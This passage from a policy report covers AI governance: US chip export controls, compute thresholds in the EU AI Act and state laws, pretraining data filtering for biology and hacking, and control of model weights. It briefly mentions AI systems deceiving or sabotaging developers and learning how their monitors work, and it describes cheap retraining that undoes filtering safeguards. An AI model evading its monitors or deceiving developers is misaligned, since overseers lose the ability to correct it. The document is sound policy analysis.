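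It is disputed whether the controls raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. One argument is that they intensify the race between the United States and China. On this view, China sees that the United States means to keep it behind, so it invests more in catching up and has less reason to trust any agreement to slow down. American leaders fear that the gap will close and press ahead too, which leaves both sides less time for safety. *The Manhattan Trap*, discussed earlier, predicts that such racing would increase the risks of war and of losing control.

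China's response to the remote-access rule fits the first part of this argument. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised to take "necessary measures". But resentment among diplomats does not show that Chinese developers test their models less carefully. The two countries would probably be competing over AI even without controls. A developer with less compute is also less able to race, whatever its government wants.

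Supporters of the controls reply that a company with a three-month lead can use up to three months for testing and security without being overtaken. Without a lead, even a cautious company might feel unable to wait. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on the leader using the time that way. It also treats the United States as a single developer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another. Limiting China's access to chips does not lengthen the lead that any of them has over the other two. An American company that slowed down for three months might stay ahead of Moonshot but lose its customers to an American competitor.

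Export controls may also affect the chances of war and of a later AI treaty. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. This gives China a reason to avoid a conflict over Taiwan, but that reason would weaken if controls pushed it to become self-sufficient. A large Chinese chip industry would also make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer track most of the world's AI chips from a few factories in Taiwan. These effects come from the policy rather than from compute itself, so they do not count towards causal weight.

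For misuse by small groups, the main effect of chip controls is delay. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers also delays when criminals can download a model with a given capability. In cybersecurity, a gap of six or seven months gives defenders time to find and fix vulnerabilities using better models than most attackers have. The same delay helps much less against biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to prepare than a software update.

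## Laws that use training compute to decide who is regulated

Several laws use compute thresholds to decide which AI models carry legal duties. Unlike export controls, which are meant to reduce the amount of compute a rival can use, these thresholds don't limit how much compute anyone can use.

How much compute causes risk hardly matters for a law like this. A doctor can use fever to decide which patients to test for an infection, even though the fever didn't cause the infection and lowering it won't cure anyone. What matters is how well training compute predicts which models are dangerous, and what the regulator then does about them:

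risk reduction ≈ share of the risk that comes from covered models × fraction of that risk the duties remove

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models above a compute threshold account for 80 percent of some risk, and that the law's duties remove a tenth of the risk from those models. The law then cuts the total risk by 8 percent. A threshold that covered all of the risk would raise this only to 10 percent, while duties twice as effective would raise it to 16 percent.

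### The lines in force

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it the first living example of a compute threshold. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the order also had a trigger for data centres able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. By then California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a state bill with its own compute threshold, but the state's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses the 10²⁶ threshold again.

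The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 51*). The provider can contest this by showing that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The criteria it must consider, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute.

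New York and Illinois have adopted California's compute threshold, with nearly identical definitions (New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). All three states reserve their heaviest duties for developers that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

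| Law | Training operations | Revenue test | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million | January 2027 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice because leading developers operate in those states as well as everywhere else.

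### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute for pre-training before it starts, using a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, working out how to adjust each active parameter takes about four more.

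For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

The model's training compute is above the EU threshold and well below California's. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the EU threshold if trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, and California's if trained on 83 trillion.

Someone who knows the hardware can check the result by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. At 40 percent of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 53 days to perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe both methods.

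AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would therefore cross California's threshold, though neither stage would do so alone.

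Under the EU's rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes responsible for it when the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute (Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*). For the model above, the threshold would be 6 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most fine-tuning takes.

### Should the line rise or fall?

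The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023, when few models came near it. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass it within months and the Commission had not committed to changing it, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*).

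Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the handful of models at the frontier has to rise as developers train with more compute. But if it is meant to cover every model with some dangerous ability, it has to fall, because better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach that ability. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble, gives algorithmic improvements as a reason to adjust the Act's threshold. On their own, those improvements would be a reason to lower it, but France and Germany want to raise it.

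California chose to regulate frontier models. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they keep applying to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". In the same law, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The EU can adapt more quickly because the Commission can change its compute threshold without a new law, though it has not done so yet.

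### Capability that training totals miss

Moving the line could account for more efficient pre-training, but developers now improve models in several other ways too, and equal amounts of compute no longer produce similar gains. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which solved 10 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71 percent after 8,000 steps of it. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If a developer added the same proportion to a model pre-trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, and a much more capable model would still be under the EU line.

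Some compute isn't counted. In distillation, a smaller model learns much of what it knows from a larger one, whose training usually doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. New York's law at first covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the state dropped this clause in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic text, while the state definitions don't mention it. The usual counts also leave out reward models, the separate models that score a system's attempts during reinforcement learning.

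These gaps matter less for the company with the most capable model. Reasoning training works best on a strong base model, and distillation needs a strong teacher, so that company will usually have crossed the compute threshold at some point. Training compute is most misleading as a measure of followers, who can get much of the benefit of another developer's compute without adding it to their own total.

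### Gains that need no better model

A model can also become more capable after its training ends. The position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines non-model gains as improvements that do not depend on advances in the base model, and describes three kinds that already matter.

Inference gain comes from using more compute when the model answers. With one technique for combining many attempts at a problem, Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. By the standard formula, a model of that size would need more than 400 trillion tokens of training text to reach the EU threshold. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens. So the EU's training-compute threshold is unlikely to cover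 a model this small, however much compute its users use to run it.

Systems gain comes from the software around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts or setups in which several copies of the model work together. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber espionage. Designing such a system takes skill and some compute for testing, but once the design is known, anyone can copy it.

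Asset gain comes from giving the model something its developer and testers never had, such as classified weapons research or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite a finding that specialised data can improve performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would. The finding does not show how much secret material would add, and they concede that its secrecy makes the gain very hard to estimate. Because few organisations hold such material, asset gain matters mostly for rivalry between states.

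One objection is that the base model still limits what these methods can achieve. Big Sleep and most of the other striking examples used models at or near the frontier, many of which a threshold would have covered. Goemans and colleagues reply that as weaker models improve, more people can do something dangerous, even if the most dangerous abilities remain at the frontier. Both points are sound, but they concern different failures. The threshold misses a small model that becomes dangerous through heavy use of inference compute, whereas if a hacker builds an unexpectedly powerful tool on a large model, the threshold has worked and the failure is in the tests that followed.

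### A cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Like Heim and Koessler, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a first filter. It also calls for a way to update the threshold, and adds that training a model large enough to cross it costs so much that universities and small companies stay outside the rules.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that developers release 200 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold catches 30 models, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Testing then clears the 22 harmless models, so the false alarms cost little more than the tests. Nobody tests the 2 dangerous models below the threshold. If a lower threshold would catch 60 models, including 9 dangerous ones, the regulator would pay for 30 more tests to find one more dangerous model. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost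 of a test and the harm a missed model could do, and it probably is when the risk is mass casualties.

Evaluation therefore corrects only one kind of error, and a law needs another way to cover dangerous models below the compute threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models. The definitions in the three state laws have no equivalent, so they exclude a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is.

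The EU's power may be weaker in practice than in law. Caputo points out that the AI Office, which enforces these rules, has limited resources and no obvious way to choose which of the many general-purpose models to evaluate. He expects the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives the office a clear cutoff. If he is right, raising the threshold would leave most models below it with little serious attention, even if the Commission could in theory act on them.

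### Revenue, spending and capability tests

California's annual review must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are tests of ease of use, and the main alternatives to compute differ a great deal on them:

| Trigger | Accuracy | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fair at the frontier, poor for small or distilled models | Developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can check it with access to records |
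| Company revenue | Poor alone | Very easy, from ordinary accounts |
| Spending on training | Similar to compute | Fairly easy once the law fixes a price |
| Capability tests | Potentially the best | Slow and costly, with no answer before training |

Revenue is a weak indicator of danger. A supermarket chain can earn far more than $500 million without training any model. The states exclude such companies by also requiring a developer to pass the compute line, but a start-up with billions from investors may have sold nothing in the year before it finishes a frontier model, and it would then escape the heaviest duties. Revenue is a better indicator of who can afford to comply than of risk, and ability to comply is a reasonable thing for a law to consider.

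The first version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on the compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. To prevent disputes over what a company had paid, the law valued compute at average published cloud prices in the United States at the start of training (New York State Senate). If the price of compute halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so a limit in dollars allows more compute without new legislation. This suits a law aimed at the frontier, but it would steadily exempt more of the models that can reach a fixed dangerous ability. New York's 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

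Counting all of a company's spending on AI research would include the reward models, synthetic data and experiments that a total for one training run leaves out. But auditors would have to decide which spending counts as AI research in a company that also sells advertising or cloud services.

Capability tests are a much more direct measure of danger than training compute, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to classify a model by them. But a developer cannot test a model before it exists, so a law that relied on tests alone could not impose duties on the developer before or during training, when it could still tighten security. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of what it can do at most. Testers could answer that more definitely, but they would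 have to repeat the work whenever users found a better technique. Somebody would also have to choose which models to test, and compute is still the easiest way to do that.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Another proposal, which Goemans and colleagues call entity governance, is to attach duties to the organisation. It covers a developer's internal reporting channels, safety committees and decision-making, and stricter versions would require a company to register or obtain permission to operate. It could require a company to carry out an extra review before letting a model reason for much longer than it did in testing, even if the model had no new training. It also covers models that a company uses only internally, so it is well suited to addressing the risk of losing control of a system before release.

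Most of the paper's authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would be covered by almost any such regulation. They acknowledge that licences could protect established companies from competition, and that organisational rules can turn into box-ticking.

A law that regulates companies still needs a threshold to set which companies it covers. The state laws already combine the two approaches. They use a compute threshold to identify frontier developers and a revenue threshold to select the largest, and some of their duties apply to the whole organisation. This combination is more accurate than revenue alone and easier to apply than capability tests, but it still misses small models because it relies on a compute threshold.

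Entity governance works worst for open-weight models. One company may train the model, another may build a powerful system around it, and a third may rent out the chips it runs on. Goemans and colleagues would give some responsibility to companies whose systems greatly extend a model's abilities, but they admit that these companies are hard to find among so many builders. Cloud providers could look for unusual surges in customers' computing, but a surge may look like ordinary heavy use, and inspecting what customers are doing raises privacy problems. Neither measure would catch a criminal who runs a small model on his own hardware.

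## Removing dangerous material from training data

A compute threshold does not restrict a criminal who runs a small model on his own hardware, but he is still limited by what the model learned in training. If its developer left out the specialised literature on a weapon, the model may be of little help in making one, however well it writes or programs. Because such material can be a tiny share of the training data, removing it might greatly reduce one kind of misuse while barely affecting the model's other abilities.

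Experiments since 2025 support this idea fairly well for knowledge of biology. The one large test on hacking skills gave a weaker result.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents on sensitive biology.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out of scientific papers on sensitive topics. About 92 percent of the documents passed this check and went straight into the training set. Many of the terms also appear in harmless biology, so a small classifier then identifies which of the remaining documents concern the sensitive topics. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document that contains at least two of the terms.

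The models then took two tests of what O'Brien and colleagues call proxy knowledge, which is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Both tests draw on a public set of questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 percent. Always choosing the longest answer to the original questions scores 46 percent, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, harder test, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives.

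| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then two-stage for the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder test, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps partly because they had learned general tricks for answering such questions. General performance hardly changed. Running both filtering stages on all the text added 0.83 percent to training compute.

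When O'Brien and colleagues deliberately retrained the filtered models on the missing subject, the models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards applied after training withstood. Those safeguards mostly suppress knowledge that is still in the model, so a little retraining brings it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject for the first time.

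The protection is much less impressive when measured in money. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse it costs less than $100, assuming that someone already has suitable text and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the larger obstacle. The public test questions and their accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise. How much of that effort an attacker would need is unknown.

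Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information while the model is running. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions along with passages that contained the answers, and the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes sensitive topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied information when both were used at once. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. This is reassuring when the danger lies in a single fact, but less so when an agent can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

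### Does filtering still work in larger models?

Anthropic got a smaller effect when it filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter cut the model's margin above chance by a third. Scores for general knowledge, programming and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

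Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It scored close to chance on two medical exams, but its scores in biology and other subjects did not drop noticeably. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute.

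The effect grew with the size of the model. Maiwald and colleagues found the same in protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without data on viruses. The filtered and unfiltered models performed almost the same on other proteins, but the gap between them on viral proteins widened as the models grew.

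The filtered models still improved with size, even as the gap widened. Between the smallest and largest sizes, their gain in predicting how mutations affect viral proteins was about 36 percent of the unfiltered models' gain. A regulator worried about a fixed level of danger should care more about this slower rise than about the gap. Retraining on the missing data also restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Although this cost rose with model size, Maiwald and colleagues would not rely on filtering alone and suggest also controlling access to the models or the data.

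None of these experiments measured anyone's ability to cause harm, and their models are far smaller than frontier systems. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering at a much larger scale in October 2026, with a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters. The company had found security material in the text it used midway through training and in its reinforcement learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed the security material from both and kept general programming.

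The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model still outperformed its predecessor.

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the new model is probably still more useful than the old one to a criminal choosing what to download.

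Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a more modest goal than making the model harmless. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the model can still find security flaws, though less well than other advanced models. That may keep it from giving attackers something new, but the frontier moves quickly, so successive models can stay behind it and still become more dangerous every few months.

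### Facts, skills and inclinations

The result may be weaker because hacking depends less on particular facts. A security flaw is a mistake in a program, and a model that can write and repair software already knows much of what it needs to find one. It can also run the program to check its guesses. The outcome of an unusual laboratory experiment is much harder to work out from general knowledge. To remove the basis of hacking from the training data, a developer would have to remove programming, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

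The protein experiments support this explanation for narrow knowledge. When Maiwald and colleagues excluded only some families of viruses from the training data, the models' performance fell mainly on those families. Data on the other families could not make up for the missing examples.

But the two cases differ in too many other ways to compare them directly. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of training, whereas Moonshot's reported removals came from later stages, so Kimi may have been trained on text about hacking earlier. Kimi also has more than 400 times as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Kimi was tested on carrying out a task, while the biology tests mostly measured recall. A fair comparison would remove a body of facts and a skill from the same model at the same stage, and test both in the same way.

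Hacking ability also doesn't follow automatically from general ability. The earlier Kimi K3 came close to American frontier models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in a British cybersecurity test (The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026)). Specialised training evidently matters for skills too, and the dispute is over how much of a skill remains without it.

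Filtering looks least promising for changing a model's inclinations, such as rudeness or willingness to obey a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to learn to avoid it, whereas precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. Rathi and Radford found no such drawback when they filtered out knowledge. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did.

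To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, Chen and colleagues suggest removing research papers that describe how a system could deceive or sabotage its developers. They did not test the idea, which might keep a model from learning how its monitors work but would not necessarily make the model more honest.

### Who holds the data

A government could try to control what material developers train on or what material anyone can obtain. Controlling what developers train on is much easier because few companies train frontier models, filtering costs little, and each company chooses its own training data. A country with authority over those companies could require them to filter out dangerous material.

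Controlling what people can obtain is harder. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) point out in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that a dataset is easy to copy and a hard drive is easier to hide than a data centre. They add that the supply chain runs from individual authors and laboratories through web archives to specialist sellers, so no single company controls it. Much of the relevant science has been public for years. Maiwald and colleagues used only public sequences, and they judge that most of the data an attacker would need for a protein model is also public.

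Material that scientists have not yet produced is a better target. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data about pathogens, with stricter access as the likely contribution to dangerous AI abilities rises:

| Level | Data covered, in broad terms | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
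| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits that affect how viruses harm people | Each use needs approval |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a secure computing environment, running their programs there instead of downloading the data. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists could appeal its decisions. Unlike many earlier American rules on risky research, these would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants. The restrictions would lapse for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak so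 that scientists could share data quickly.

The scheme leaves existing data alone, so it would do little at first and more as new experiments accumulated. Its effect could last, because producing biological data takes laboratories and expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that wide access to computing and software makes data one of the better remaining points of control. They concede that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. In the United States, limits on sharing data may also face the constitutional review that Curl and Rozenshtein describe.

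The levels are partly guesswork. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that training a model on measurements of what a virus does is more dangerous than training it on the virus's genetic sequence alone. Yet several existing models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences only. If larger models can infer a virus's other properties the same way, the scheme will restrict the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would then have to revise it.

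### Fifteen ways to govern data

Hausenloy and colleagues list 15 mechanisms, ten of which others had already tried or explored. They fall into five rough groups:

| Purpose | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Limit access | Restrictions on dangerous datasets; limits on who may fine-tune a model; better security for datasets; identity checks by data sellers |
| Change what models learn | Compulsory filtering; volunteers who sort safe from unsafe data; more weight on beneficial material |
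| Trace the data | Hidden markers in sensitive documents; reports to an auditor; source records from web scrapers; proof of which data trained a model; watermarks on a model's output |
| Guard the model in use | Checks on material it retrieves; classifiers on its inputs and outputs |
| Update the law | Privacy rules that cover synthetic data |

They would begin with the hidden markers, called canary tokens. An author adds a unique code to a sensitive document and registers it with a regulator, which privately tells developers to exclude any text containing the code. They would introduce reports and identity checks next, and make filtering and security compulsory only if necessary.

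The order makes sense politically because each step requires more of companies than the one before, but it puts the measure with the best experimental support last. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote in December 2024, before *Deep Ignorance* and later experiments showed how cheap and effective a filter could be. Markers protect only documents whose authors take part, and anyone copying the text can leave out the code.

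### Could a regulator check?

O'Brien and colleagues note that several frontier developers have mentioned filtering harmful text, but that none has said precisely what it removed, how much it removed, or how it judged the result. Outsiders therefore have little information for assessing the filtering.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary is meant mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. It can show that a developer used a certain archive of web pages or scientific papers, but it doesn't list every document, so it can't show whether a filter removed the few dangerous ones. But a full public list would point readers to the most sensitive material.

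Hausenloy and colleagues propose a confidential audit in which developers above a certain size would disclose their datasets to a government auditor, who could search them for sensitive topics. The auditor would still need to know that the model had trained on those files and no others. Proof-of-training-data methods are meant to verify this, but they are still at an early stage.

Checking the filter's accuracy isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on sample documents, and the most accurate was a large model with written instructions. But when they added it as a second check on a smaller classifier's decisions, the trained model's harmful knowledge rose slightly. The sample documents were synthetic and may not have resembled real training text. A regulator who approved filters based on their accuracy on these samples could have picked the wrong one.

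Tests of the finished model are more informative, provided that they distinguish a model that never learned something from one that was later trained not to reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but quickly undid the safeguard that only suppressed knowledge. An inspector with access to the weights could repeat this check without handling any dangerous text. It would show whether the model lacks the knowledge, which matters more for misuse than whether the developer's paperwork is accurate.

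### What scientists and defenders would lose

The benchmarks suggest that filtered models retain ordinary biology knowledge, but they don't test how well those models help a virologist who needs the removed material to develop a vaccine. Filtering makes a model less useful to her, and a broader filter would make this worse. Broader filters may still be necessary, because advanced models can work out much of a subject from related subjects. Removing enough chemistry and biology to prevent this could make a model far less useful for medicine.

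A developer that keeps its weights private can avoid part of the conflict. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the removed material, since a filtered model can still use information supplied to it, which is also why filtering is a limited safeguard. The developer could also train a second model on the full data and offer it only to approved laboratories. Neither option suits an open-weight model, because it is released to everyone at once.

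The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has looked at for years. Filtering that makes a model less useful to attackers probably makes it less useful to those organisations too. Defenders with access to stronger closed models lose less, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project may not be able to afford them.

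### Synthetic text and developers who do not filter

A filter that removes dangerous material from human writing can miss the same knowledge in text written by another model. Hausenloy and colleagues reason that a model without a dangerous ability cannot teach it to others, so the danger comes from systems outside the rules. But it can also come from a company that follows the rules, if the company trains a model on everything and adds safeguards only at the end. The version without safeguards could write harmful text that ends up in another model's training data. A filtering rule would therefore have to cover synthetic text and the models that produce it.

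Developers who refuse to filter are a bigger problem. If three open-weight models are equally capable and two were trained on filtered data, a criminal can download the third. The benefit of one company's filter depends on which other models are available, and it can be close to zero even when the filter works perfectly. Older unfiltered models also remain available.

Filtering by the developer of the most capable open-weight model still delays the spread of the removed ability until an unfiltered competitor catches up. The delay could be as short as a few months, and to make it longer, a government would have to get the other leading open-weight developers to filter too. Most of the strongest ones are Chinese, so a US or EU rule would not be enough. China may have its own reasons to act. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI technology for generating malware and on tools that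 help find software flaws, The Indian Express reports. The draft cites risks to critical infrastructure and government systems.

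## Controlling model weights: export rules, theft and open release

A developer has to filter, test and safeguard a model before publishing its weights, because afterwards it cannot change the copies other people hold. Governments also can do almost nothing to take back published weights, though they can do a lot to control who gets unpublished ones.

A leading model is very expensive to train but inexpensive to copy. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model takes more equipment, since the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, but a small company can rent that many. Popular models also spread too widely for anyone to trace every copy. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*, a 2026 legal analysis, reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's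 Qwen models more than a billion times. About 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, start from Qwen.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added an export control on model weights to the existing controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and could also support cyberattacks, military operations and mass surveillance.

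The control applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporters needed no licence to send these weights to companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries, unless the recipient was located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models or any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

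The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) applied beyond American developers. It also covered weights produced in foreign data centres that used controlled chips, and fine-tuned versions of those weights. Cloud companies with special authorisation to build data centres abroad could not train a covered model outside the United States and its listed allies, but they could fine-tune one there using up to 25 percent of the original training operations. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, that would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model.

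The rule did not restrict publishing weights, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and its guidelines for data centres exempted "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one Indian customer, but not to post them on a website where the Chinese military could download them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this exemption undermined the controls. The exemption was reasonable for weights that were already public, since a licence requirement could not bring them back, but it also covered unpublished models, for which a restriction could still have worked.

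No company ever had to comply with the control on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the government announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditing agency, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although officials were treating it as already repealed. The government formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, in the same regulation that restricted remote access to chips (Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026)). The episode therefore provides a lot of evidence about how durable such a rule is, but none about how well it would have worked.

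Events in June 2026 give better evidence of what a government can do with a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them only days earlier, as Mondaq describes. The department exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. The letter could cut off most of the world because Anthropic controlled the only authorised copies. It would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights.

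### Protecting weights from theft

Keeping weights unpublished helps only if nobody steals them. The usual yardstick for security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It defines five levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
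| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

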